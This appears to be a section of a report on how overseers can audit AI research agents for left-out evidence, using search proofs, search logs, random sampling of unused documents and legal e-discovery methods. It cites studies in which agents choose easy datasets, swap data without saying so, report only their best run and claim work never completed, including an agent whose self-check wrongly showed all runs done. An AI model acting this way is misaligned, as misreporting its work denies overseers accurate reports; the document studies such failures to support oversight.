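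Documents have no single natural order, so text search needs a different structure. A search engine typically keeps an index that lists, for each word, the documents containing it. *Authenticating the Query Results of Text Search Engines* (Pang and Mouratidis, 2008) describes a scheme in which the owner signs each list, sorted so that the documents where the word carries the most weight come first. The engine reads down the lists for the words in the query and stops when no document further down could outscore the lowest-ranked result. As proof, it returns the entries it read, so that the user can recalculate the scores and confirm it stopped in the right place.

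One version of the scheme also has to prove that a document does *not* contain a word, and it again uses neighbouring entries to do so. If "dark" and "in" are adjacent in a document's signed alphabetical word list, the document can't contain "house", which would come between them.

These proofs are quick to produce and check. Pang and Mouratidis tested their scheme on 172,961 newspaper articles. On 2008 hardware, the best version took under 50 milliseconds to answer a three-word query with 20 results, and under 10 to verify the answer. They suggest archiving the proofs as an audit trail for later decisions, and a search log would serve as that archive. But the proof covers only the number of results requested. If the agent asks for 20 and a null trial ranks 21st, the results will omit the trial even though the proof is valid.

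Many newer search tools compare meanings instead of words. They turn each document and query into a vector, a long list of numbers, and look for the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Checking every document would be slow, so they use shortcuts that examine only a small part of the collection and sometimes miss the closest match.

V3DB and the more recent *Atlas* both let a provider prove that it followed such a shortcut correctly. In V3DB, the provider publishes a commitment to each version of its index. If a client challenges a result, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran the agreed procedure on that version without revealing the contents. Qiu and colleagues don't address the problem of a provider that refuses to produce a proof. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a popular method that searches by following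 links between similar items. It takes 0.8 seconds to produce a proof for a standard set of one million vectors, and 2.0 seconds for one of 100 million. The client can verify the proof for the smaller set in 40 milliseconds.

At these speeds, a provider could plausibly attach a proof to every search a research agent makes. However, the guarantee is weaker than Pang and Tan's, because it shows only that the provider ran the shortcut honestly, and the shortcut can miss matches. In practical settings, Atlas found the true closest match in more than 90% of queries on every test set, so some correctly proved searches still missed it. The proof also doesn't cover how the index was built. A provider could build an index with hardly any links leading to the null trials, answer every query honestly, and still rarely return those trials. Avramov and colleagues say that existing techniques can check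 how an index was built, but treat this as a separate task.

On the open web, someone has to create the collection before anyone can commit to it. *Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (2012) proposes a trusted crawler that signs the set of pages it visits, so that a search engine can prove it omitted no matching page from that set. The proof doesn't cover pages the crawler never visited.

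These methods also take the query as given. If the agent searches for the supplement's brand name and the 25 missing studies use only its chemical name, the report will omit half of the evidence even if the search engine proves that it returned every match.

### What stands in the way of disclosure

A log that contains everything in the table may be impossible to hand over, because the queries can reveal a patient's illness or a company's plans. Hashing the queries is not enough, since someone who suspects a particular query can hash it and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to each query before hashing it, as Pang and Tan do for short records.

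The documents may be under licence, and the index and ranking method may be trade secrets. Qiu and colleagues consider it unacceptable to publish a proprietary collection to "prove innocence". The provider could run the search inside secure hardware that certifies which program it ran, but the overseer would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the provider would have to use the hardware for every search in case someone later asks about one. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems but require more computation for each search that someone challenges.

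The same query can also return different results at different times or for different users. MEDLINE added over 900,000 records in the 2018 fiscal year, and databases revise old records too. Web search engines may tailor results to the user, so Rethlefsen and colleagues recommend stating whether the searcher took steps to prevent this, such as using a private browsing window. Rerunning a query a month later is therefore poor evidence of what the agent received. Saving the results at the time of the search solves this problem if the licence allows it. If it doesn't, an auditor can still use a saved hash to check whether a later copy of a document matches the one the agent read.

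A company can disclose part of a log and still prove that the part belongs to the timestamped log. To make this possible, the software hashes each field separately and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The company can then reveal the titles and ranks of the results while withholding the queries and the full texts. The overseer could also choose some entries at random, after the timestamp, and ask to see those in full.

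Somebody still has to read a withheld document to determine whether it was relevant. A trusted auditor could inspect the complete log and the licensed texts under a confidentiality agreement, apply the overseer's relevance rule and margin, and report only whether there was a material omission. The overseer would then depend on the auditor's judgement of relevance, and even experts often disagree about what is relevant. A second auditor could judge a sample of the same documents to show how much the verdict depends on the auditor.

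## Reading the log for evidence that was found and not reported

A complete search log lists the evidence available to an agent when it wrote its report. An overseer can check the log for relevant studies that the searches returned but the report leaves out.

It makes sense to start with the least ambiguous evidence, so the overseer first compares the documents the agent opened with those it cited, because the agent had a chance to read every document it opened. The overseer then lists the documents that a search returned but the agent never opened, reads the queries in order for wording that favours one answer, and finally checks how the search ended, especially whether it stopped at the first favourable result.

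Ordinary software can make both lists by matching document identifiers, so this step doesn't require trusting a language model. Someone then has to apply the relevance rule to every document on the lists, regardless of its findings.

### A short log for the blood-pressure case

Suppose the log behind the blood-pressure report contains only three queries. The table below counts each document once, under the query that first returned it. Null trials are relevant trials that found little or no effect.

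| Query | New results | Opened | Cited | Null trials opened but not cited | Null trials never opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brand name, "blood pressure" | 20 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 2. Brand name, "lowers blood pressure" | 14 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Brand name, "hypertension benefit" | 11 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 28 | 25 | 2 | 5 |

The overseer can get the numbers of results, opened documents and citations from the log and the report, but has to look at the documents to count the null trials.

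The agent opened 28 documents and cited 25. Of the three it didn't cite, one is a study in rats, which the relevance rule excludes. The other two are null trials that meet the rule, and the agent had the text of both when it wrote that the supplement works. The searches also returned 17 documents that the agent never opened, of which 12 are irrelevant and five are null trials.

The overseer reads these 20 documents and finds seven of the missing studies, a rate of about one in three, compared with one in 400 among all the unused documents. But seven are not enough to settle the verdict. If they average 1 mmHg, like the missing studies as a whole, including them lowers the average from 5 to 4.1 mmHg, which is within the margin. No query returned the other 18 missing studies, so they are not in the log.

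The queries may explain why. Query 1 used neutral wording, and six of the 16 relevant trials it returned were null. The agent opened two of these and then began adding words that suggest a benefit to its queries. Only one of the nine new relevant trials from query 2 was null, and none of the seven from query 3 were. The agent may have been reusing the overseer's wording, since the overseer had asked whether the supplement lowers blood pressure. The searches it didn't run are more informative. It never searched for "no effect", even after reading two trials that found none, or for the supplement's chemical name.

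The agent had ten favourable results after query 1 and kept searching, so it did not stop at the first one. Query 3 still found relevant trials that the earlier queries had missed. If the searches had been running out of evidence, they would mostly have returned documents the agent had already seen. If the log also shows that the agent chose to stop rather than hitting a limit, the overseer can conclude that it stopped too early, though not why.

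### Following evidence from one model to the next

In many deep research products, several models share the work, and evidence can be lost when one passes its notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-source systems in which searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. An automated method checked sentences against the material given to the model that wrote them, to identify where unsupported or badly cited claims entered. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. On a sample of 50 sentences, the method gave the same verdict as human annotators 76% of the time.

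This method works backwards from sentences in the report, so it can't find a study that the report never mentions. An overseer could work forwards instead, taking a null trial from a search result and checking each set of notes in turn until one omits it.

Summaries that combine many documents are a sensible place to look first. In AI-Q, the searcher summarised all the results of a query together, and 62.0% of its sampled sentences contained a mistake. In another system, MS-Agent, the searcher summarised one document at a time, and only 0.9% did. These mistakes were unsupported or badly cited sentences, not omissions, and the two systems also differ in other ways. Still, a model that often mixes up which source said what will probably also leave some sources out.

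### Why the amount left out is a poor alarm

An overseer might be alarmed to learn that the agent cited only 25 of the 45 documents that its searches returned. But leaving most things out is normal, even when a coding agent summarises its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define omission as the share of an agent's logged actions that no claim in its closing summary refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

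By this measure, they found a mean omission of 0.906, which means that summaries mention about one action in eleven. They also looked at whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code, which is a rough sign that something was wrong. Omission was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened. The difference is statistically significant but much too small to identify the bad sessions.

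The length of the summaries alone explains most of the omission rate. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary had four claims, each of which the method matches to at most one action. A four-claim summary of 59 actions would therefore have an omission rate of at least 0.93, even if it were perfectly candid.

The rate also depends on what the overseer divides by. In the blood-pressure log, the agent left out 11% of the documents it opened, 44% of the documents its searches returned, and 99.75% of the archive. The overseer can't tell from any of these figures whether the report is misleading.

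An auditor learns more by asking whether the omissions favour one side. Suppose the agent opened 27 relevant trials, cited the 25 that found a benefit and left out the two that were null. There are 351 ways to choose two trials from 27, and only one of them picks both null trials. If the agent had dropped two trials at random, for reasons unrelated to their results, the chance of losing exactly those two would have been 1 in 351, or about 0.3%. Chance is even less likely to be the explanation because the agent opened every favourable trial that its searches returned but left five null trials unopened.

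This still doesn't show that the agent dropped the trials *because* of their results. The null trials might have been smaller, and the agent might have excluded small trials. The overseer can test that explanation by looking for cited trials that are just as small. If the agent excluded small trials only when they were null, size alone doesn't explain the exclusions.

### How well a model reads the log

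A real log may run to thousands of entries, so overseers will want a language model to read it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much a log helps such a reader. They studied two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task, run experiments and write a paper.

Luo and colleagues invented the task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for learning the rule from examples, and Luo and colleagues checked the resulting research for four kinds of failure.

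A system might test its method only on easy problems. Luo and colleagues gave AI research systems a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, with meaningless names. Each dataset came with a "best previous score", which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 47.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't see the previous scores.

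A system might also train on the test data. To detect this, Luo and colleagues mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test items, so that a method that hadn't trained on them should score at most about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had accessed the test data. But both systems sometimes replaced the data they were given with a subset or with data they had generated, without disclosing this in their papers. The AI Scientist v2 reported perfect accuracy in three of 20 runs.

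Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would report whichever measure made them look better. They supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and rigged the test data so that one came out lower. Neither system consistently chose the higher-scoring measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first.

The remaining failure, running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test result, is the most similar to leaving out null trials. Both systems use a scoring step to decide which experiment to take forward. Luo and colleagues gave this step five finished experiments, first with their original results and then with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment when given the original scores, but chose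 it in 49.0% of 200 trials after the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1.0% to 10.0%. If a paper presents only the chosen experiment, readers can't tell that the other four were run.

Luo and colleagues then used another model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor. For each failure, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the failure. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

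| Failure | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Its F1 score, which balances the share of failures caught against the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The auditor caught twice as many cases of selective reporting, with hardly any more false alarms.

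These figures may overstate the auditor's ability. Its instructions named the failure to look for and included rules for detecting it, whereas an overseer usually doesn't know what is wrong. Luo and colleagues also had to create some of the faulty projects by editing the code and logs of sound ones, and those edits may be easier to spot than natural faults. But the auditor was a fast, inexpensive model that is now more than a year old, and a current model might do better. The experiment added the logs and the code together, so it doesn't show how much the logs alone contributed.

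The remaining errors matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are faulty. At the error rates above, an auditor with logs and code would flag 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound reports. Only 22% of the flagged reports would be faulty, so the overseer should treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, not to reject the report. Of the 652 reports the auditor passed, 22 would be faulty, so a pass would lower the chance that a report is faulty from 10% to about 3%. With the paper alone, 11% of the flagged reports would be faulty, barely more than the 10% expected from picking reports at random.

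Another model might make the opposite error and be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether a log supported the agent's claims, then compared 99 of its verdicts with hand coding. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported, and rejected only seven of the 36 supported claims. In one unsupported claim, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only text searches through the test files.

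Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich responded by drawing no conclusions from the rate of unsupported claims that the model had produced. Overseers should be equally strict and check a sample of a model's verdicts by hand before relying on it to read logs. The sample should include logs that the model passed, because rechecking only the flagged logs will reveal false alarms but not logs that the model should have flagged.

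People may not read logs very well either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which participants found basic logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

### When a cited study hides a null result

Comparing lists of documents can't reveal that the agent cited a study but left out its null result. Suppose one of the cited trials found an average fall of 1 mmHg overall and 6 mmHg among men over 60, and the report gives 6 mmHg as the trial's result. The trial would pass every comparison so far, because the agent opened it and cited it, and the number 6 appears in its text.

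A matching number proves very little, because the paper may misdescribe what it measures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found such misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents. Some were standard deviations presented as averages, and others came from a single run but were presented as the average of several. Most would have passed a check that looked only for the value.

The check fails because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value will match something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed this by altering reported numbers slightly, so that they were certainly wrong. In 88% of cases, the altered number still appeared somewhere in the files.

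Their own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it fits its context well and fits better than all the others. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But the checker certified only about a quarter of the claims, and annotators could trace most of the rest to a proper source, so an overseer shouldn't treat an uncertified number as false.

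A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, made different mistakes when given the annotators' written guide and the three best matches for each number. It recognised nearly all of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods worked best together. Among the claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, both methods accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were correct.

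The checker needs clearly labeled result files, which published trials don't have. An overseer of a research agent can get some of the same protection by deciding in advance which outcome counts, such as the average change across all participants, and taking that figure from each cited trial. The report's 6 mmHg would then appear next to the trial's 1 mmHg.

### Why the agent's own checklist is not enough

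The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined come from a larger benchmark, described in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, along directions that scientists had proposed. A model judge found that 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check. In 68 of them, the agent claimed work that it had not completed.

A log can show that all the work is complete even when planned experiments are missing. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check its progress against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never been scheduled. The model continued to rely on this result in later reviews.

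A research agent could make the same mistake by listing the studies it had found and then confirming that it had read them all. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. A log reader should therefore ignore any completeness check the agent ran on itself, unless the agent used a list from another source.

The integrity verdicts depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model, running in different software, regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas the original judge had passed six.

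### Do agents hide unfavourable results?

The evidence of selective reporting is mixed. The clearest case comes from InnovationEval, which Owen published for the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents in it made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after removing selection that went beyond what the task's rules allowed.

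Reporting only the best run can make a method seem better when it hasn't improved. Suppose an agent runs the same method ten times, and the scores differ only by luck and follow a bell curve. On average, the best of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the agent can report a 3-point gain from an unchanged method. The reported score comes from a real run, so an auditor can detect the problem only from a record of the other nine.

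In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. To their surprise, the agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In one run, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget and overturned its own headline claim. In the other, a new experiment seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, which might have made a more exciting paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

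The difference may be due to the agents having different goals. Those in InnovationEval were submitting scores, which an agent can raise by running the method again. Those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were writing papers for reviewers, and AI reviewers criticised their drafts along the way. This explanation is a guess, because the evidence is only two research questions on one side and a second-hand summary on the other. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the judge found fault on 5% of the criteria about selective reporting, compared with 52% of those about whether the paper matched the code. Selective reporting may have been rare, or it may have been harder to spot.

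The study by Kirgis and colleagues also shows that reading a log can clear an agent of suspicion. One of the original authors, judging from the paper, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agent had changed direction along the way, but the logs showed no sign that it had concealed any experiments.

Both agents nevertheless stopped exploring too early. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this a huge leap. Stopping early can therefore exaggerate a negative finding as easily as a positive one. If the blood-pressure agent had reported that the supplement does nothing, the overseer would need to check just as carefully for favourable trials that the agent had skipped.

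## Sampling the documents that the system did not use

The search log led the overseer to only seven of the 25 missing studies, because no query had returned the other 18. To learn whether such studies exist, someone has to read documents that the agent never retrieved. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that this is necessary. A checker who reads only the documents the agent used would see the same thing whether none or all of the other 10,000 were relevant.

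Reading all 10,000 documents would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so the overseer can read a random sample and use it to estimate what the rest contain.

### The elusion test

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other side's requests cover, and often uses software to find them in a very large collection. The receiving side can't see what the software left behind. Lawyers estimate how many relevant documents the search missed with an elusion test. ACEDS, an association for specialists in this work, describes the test as a random sample of everything that nobody plans to hand over or review.

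To run the test on a research agent, the overseer waits until the report is final, lists every document in the pool that the report doesn't use, and draws n of them at random. Assessors then apply the relevance rule to each one. Knowing what the agent did with a document might influence them, so the overseer mixes in some documents that the report cites and removes any sign of which ones those are.

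Let N be the number of unused documents, k the number of relevant ones in the sample, and F the number of relevant documents that the report used. Then

elusion rate ≈ k / n

missing documents ≈ N × k / n

recall ≈ F / (F + N × k / n)

In the blood-pressure case, N is 10,000 and F is 25. The true elusion rate is 25 in 10,000, or 0.25%, and the true recall is 50%. A sample of 300 will contain none of the missing studies about 47% of the time, and the overseer will then estimate a recall of 100%. It will contain exactly one about 36% of the time, and the estimates will then be 33 missing studies and 43% recall. If it contains two, the estimated recall is 27%. A sample of 300 can't produce an estimate between 43% and 100%, so whenever it overestimates recall, the estimate will be 100%.

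A low elusion rate can also be falsely reassuring. The agent's developer could truthfully say that 99.75% of the documents the agent passed over were irrelevant, even though the agent missed half of the evidence. The rate is low mainly because the archive contains so little on the subject.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, because it doesn't check whether the documents counted as relevant really are. The paper recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they read and rejected. If the assessors found that only 15 of the 25 cited studies met the relevance rule, the true recall would be 15 out of 40, or 37.5%.

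### What an empty sample proves

If a random sample of n unused documents contains nothing relevant, the overseer can be 95% confident that the elusion rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the elusion rate is e, the chance that the sample contains no relevant documents is about (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when e is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

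For 300 documents, 3/n is 1%, so as many as 100 of the 10,000 unused documents could be relevant. Recall could then be as low as 25 out of 125, or 20%.

| Documents sampled | Chance of finding any of the 25 missing studies | Chance of finding one particular document | Most that could be missing if the sample is empty | Lowest possible recall in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 1% | 300 | 8% |
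| 300 | 53% | 3% | 100 | 20% |
| 1,200 | 96% | 12% | 25 | 50% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 30% | 10 | 71% |

The rule of three slightly overestimates the sample needed when the sample is a large part of the pool. A random sample of n documents from a pool of N excludes any given missing document with probability 1 − n/N, and excludes all m missing documents with probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵐ. By this formula, the overseer needs to sample about 1,130 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 25 missing studies, compared with 1,200 by the rule of three.

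The overseer decided earlier that nine missing studies would be a material omission. Setting (1 − n/10,000)⁹ to 5% gives a sample size, n, of about 2,830. If the sample contains no missing studies, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than nine are missing. But this test will fail many acceptable reports. If a report is missing only three studies, which is not material, the sample will contain at least one of them 63% of the time, and the overseer will have to read more before clearing the report.

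A cleverer way of choosing documents can't improve on this by much. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of clearing a report that is missing m or more relevant documents, and β the chance of failing to clear a report that is missing none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that when nothing is missing, any valid method has to inspect at least

(1 − β − δ) × N / m

unused documents on average, even if it chooses each one in light of what the earlier ones contained. With m at nine and both error rates at 5%, the minimum is 1,000 documents. The theorem covers methods that must work wherever the missing documents happen to be. An overseer with a good idea of where to look may find an omission much sooner, but can't use that idea alone to show that nothing is missing elsewhere.

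Sampling works worst when the system left out a single decisive document, such as a notice retracting the largest trial. A random sample of 300 of the 10,000 documents will include the notice only 3% of the time. The overseer would have to sample 9,500 to have a 95% chance of including it. A random sample can therefore support a claim about how many documents are missing, but it can rarely support a claim that no important document is missing.

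Practitioners sometimes choose a sample size by its margin of error. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the legal industry on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. But 2% of the archive's unused documents is 200, eight times the number of missing studies. A sample of 2,399 would typically contain six of the missing studies, giving the correct estimate of 25. Finding six would also be consistent with 11 to 50 missing studies, and so with a recall of 33% to 69%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors of encouraging confusion by quoting margins of error as if they applied to recall.

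The guarantee also depends on fixing the report and the sampling rule before anyone sees the results. Suppose the overseer finds two missing studies and sends the report back, and the agent adds them. The original sample now contains no omissions, but only because the agent learned which studies the overseer had found missing. The overseer needs a new sample to check the revised report. Sampling until the result looks acceptable causes a similar problem unless the overseer planned for it in the calculation.

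### A court's validation protocol

Courts have turned these ideas into rules for opposing sides. The order on search methods in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, 2018) divides a party's documents into groups and sets a sample size for each.

| Group | Sample if software excluded documents | Sample if people reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|
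| Documents identified as relevant | 500 | 500 |
| Documents a person read and rejected | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents the software excluded unread | 2,000 | – |

The party combines the 3,000 documents and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer isn't told which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it. To estimate how many relevant documents each group contains, the party multiplies the group's size by the share of its sample that the lawyer judged relevant. Estimated recall is the number of relevant documents found divided by the estimated total across all the groups.

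The order describes an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't set it as a required minimum. The other side receives the relevant documents found in the sample, except privileged ones, and both sides consider whether those documents are new and important or just duplicates. A review can therefore pass with a lower recall if it missed only marginal documents, or fail despite a higher one. This is close to asking whether an omission is material, although the order leaves the answer to negotiation and, if that fails, to a court-appointed special master.

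For the blood-pressure report, an overseer could read the 25 cited documents and the three that the agent opened but didn't cite, then sample 2,000 of the 9,997 it never opened. On average, that sample would contain between four and five of the missing studies.

The protocol covers only documents that survived earlier filtering, such as a keyword search, and assumes that the filtered set has already been shown to be adequate. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* objects to exempting keyword filters from validation, because recall should be measured against all the relevant documents in the original collection, whichever step excluded them. An overseer who sampled only from the agent's search results would make the same mistake, because the sample could not include the 18 missing studies that no query returned.

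### When lawyers overestimated their own search

The classic evidence that searchers can't judge their own recall comes from Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). They studied STAIRS, an IBM keyword search system that held almost 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into queries. Each lawyer read the results and could ask for further searches. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

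Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 of the requests. It averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. This surprised the lawyers. On average, 79% of the documents they received had been relevant, so the results looked good, and they could not tell from those documents how much was missing.

This was hard to measure because relevant documents were so rare. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) puts the usual number at 100 to 200 per request, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection, about as rare as the relevant studies in the blood-pressure archive. As a control, the researchers drew a random sample from the whole collection. It contained no missed relevant documents, so on that evidence alone they might have concluded that the lawyers were right.

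The researchers instead looked where missed documents were likely to be. Suppose a successful query required four terms, A, B, C and D. The results would have excluded a document that contained only A, B and C, though it could well be about the same subject. The researchers formed a separate group for each combination of terms, leaving out documents with all four terms (which the lawyers had already seen) and documents with none. Four terms give 14 such groups, which don't overlap. The researchers also added synonyms to the queries to widen the groups. They then sent random samples from the groups to the lawyers, who didn't know that these weren't ordinary search results.

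Blair and Maron used the share of documents that the lawyers accepted to estimate how many relevant documents the groups contained. They did not count relevant documents outside the groups, so their recall figures are upper limits. They wrote that they might have found fewer than half of the missing documents.

The missed documents often used different words for the same thing. The lawyers had searched for "accident", but people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Those who criticised the event were more likely to call it an accident, so searching for that word unintentionally favoured the critics' account.

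STAIRS matched exact words, whereas a modern search tool would probably connect "accident" with "incident", so the 20% figure doesn't apply to research agents. At the time, the computer scientist Gerard Salton argued that this level of recall was typical of existing systems and even quite good. But his argument doesn't support the lawyers' belief that they had found more than three-quarters of the evidence.

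### Sampling where omissions are likely

An overseer can borrow Blair and Maron's approach and still sample the rest of the pool. Suppose 500 of the unused documents mention the supplement's chemical name, and 20 of the 25 missing studies are among them. The overseer still samples 300 documents, but takes 200 from this group and 100 from the other 9,500. On average, the 200 will include eight of the missing studies, and the chance that they include none is well under 0.1%. A simple random sample of 300 had a 47% chance of including none.

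The overseer can't simply apply the combined sample's relevance rate to the whole pool, because the sample deliberately contains too many promising documents. The remedy is to count each relevant document as 1/p documents, where p was its chance of selection:

missing documents ≈ sum of 1/p over the relevant documents in the sample

In the group of 500, p is 200/500, so each relevant document sampled counts as 2.5, and the eight found give an estimate of 20 missing studies. Those eight alone would lower the report's average by 0.97 mmHg, which is just within the overseer's margin. Twenty such studies would lower it by about 1.8 mmHg, so the omission is material.

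The estimate is unbiased because a relevant document enters the sample with probability p and then adds 1/p to the estimate, so on average it adds one. The estimate stays unbiased even if the overseer guesses badly where the omissions are, provided that every document has some chance of selection and the overseer records that chance. If the overseer had ignored the other 9,500 documents, as Blair and Maron had to, the result would be only a lower bound on the number missing.

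Those 9,500 documents contain the other five missing studies. The sample of 100 will include one of them about 5% of the time, and that study will count as 95. The estimate will be about 20 in most samples and far too high in a few, but it will average 25 over many samples. If one document dominates the estimate, the overseer should sample more of the group it came from.

Weighting the sample makes it easier to find omissions but harder to rule them out. If the 100 documents from the larger group contain nothing relevant, then by the rule of three up to 3% of that group, or 285 documents, could still be relevant. If a simple random sample of 300 had contained nothing relevant, the limit would have been 100 documents for the entire pool. An overseer who suspects an omission should therefore weight the sample heavily towards the suspicious documents, while one who needs to certify a report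 should sample more evenly.

### How labelling errors swamp the estimate

So far we have assumed that the assessors make no mistakes. If they do, false omissions can far outnumber the real ones in a sample, just as they can when a model judges the whole archive. If the assessors wrongly judge 1% of the irrelevant documents to be relevant, the overseer will typically estimate recall at about 17% instead of 50%.

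In a weighted sample, wrongly accepting one irrelevant document from the group of 9,500 would add 95 nonexistent studies to the estimate.

Rereading the documents that assessors accepted will catch wrong acceptances, but not wrong rejections. Those are hidden among thousands of correct rejections, and they make the agent's recall look higher than it is. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) examines a legal review in which junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert considered relevant. If the overseer's assessors did the same, the estimated number of missing studies would fall from 25 to between 16 and 17, and recall would appear to be 60%.

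Wrong rejections also weaken the guarantee from an empty sample. If the assessors recognise a share s of relevant documents, the rule of three becomes 3/(n × s). When s is 66%, up to 15 studies could be missing after an empty sample of 3,000, instead of 10, and the lowest possible recall falls from 71% to 62%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their own bound on missed documents to imperfect assessors, but only if the overseer knows a minimum value for s.

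An auditor can measure s by hiding documents known to be relevant in the sample and counting how many the assessors accept. The 25 cited studies could be used, but they might be unusually easy to recognise, since the agent found them with a few simple queries. A study that mentions blood pressure only in a table of secondary outcomes is a better test. Rereading a random selection of the rejected documents also helps, though most selections of manageable size will contain none that were wrongly rejected.

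### Language models as assessors

A language model can judge all 10,000 documents, but recent results suggest that its judgements aren't accurate enough to remove the uncertainty of sampling. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Mackenzie (2026) tested several models and found that they consistently gave inflated scores to passages that didn't meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence. Passage length and superficial word matches could also sway their scores. In the blood-pressure archive, such a model might accept a rat study or a news item just because it mentions the supplement and hypertension.

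Studies that report high agreement between models and people don't necessarily contradict this. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), a comparatively small model matched human annotators' ratings exactly 73.7% of the time and came within one point 91.7% of the time. Pinterest uses the ratings to compare versions of its search engine, where many small errors can average out. In an elusion test, a one-point error can cause an irrelevant document to be counted as an omission.

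*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) compared models' relevance judgements with existing human ones and found that agreement depended heavily on how the prompt described the topic. So an overseer should give the model the full relevance rule and test the exact prompt on documents that people have already judged. The paper also found that, most of the time, the open models it tested agreed with people more than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did, though both of those are now old.

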